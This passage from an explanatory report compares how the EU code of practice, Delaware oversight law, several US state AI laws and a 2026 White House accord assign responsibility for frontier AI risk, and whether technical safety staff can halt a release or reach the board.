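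Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A board or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives are responsible for the risk in their own areas, and in the code's model arrangement these executives may be the heads of research and product. Another executive supports and monitors them. Internal or outside reviewers tell the overseeing body whether the company's risk management works as a whole.

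The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule could have helped Jan Leike's team at OpenAI when it was asking for the computing power the company had promised. But the code sets no percentage, so a company can argue that a small amount is enough.

Under the code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. The code does not specify who in the company decides this. A chief scientist could be responsible for controlling a risk without having the right to refuse a release.

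| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can a named technical person stop a release? | Can a named technical person reach the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's oversight duties | In force; no Supreme Court ruling on officers' oversight | No | Officers must report red flags, but usually may report to the chief executive |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the AI Act behind it | No | Reviewers report to a board or similar body; the company chooses them |
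| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No personal right; directors receive anonymous reports quarterly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits start in 2028 | The audit duty creates no such right | The audit duty creates no such right |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | No | Teams that run the controls report to a board committee; the accord names nobody |

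### The White House accord

Six executives signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, they were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Safe Superintelligence did not sign.

Of the accord's four layers of control, the board committee is the most relevant to technical staff. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says the committee should receive reports from both the auditors and "the teams operating the controls". Read literally, this gives safety staff a route to independent directors, but a company could also meet the promise by letting the chief executive summarise those teams' findings.

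CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that White House officials met representatives of the companies on 3 December to set dates. By the end of December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The officials belong to a government task force that is also writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around early February.

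Trump described the approach as self-policing, which is also the main criticism of it. The companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. It says only that turning the promises into law may make sense over time. Crowell & Moring noted in October that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same ideas. The firm also warned that the companies' plan to meet and agree on standards could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

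The accord could still have some legal effect through Delaware law. A board that promised to create a committee and never did would find it harder to claim that it had tried in good faith to oversee safety. Once the committee exists, its members will receive written warnings and take a legal risk if they consciously ignore them.
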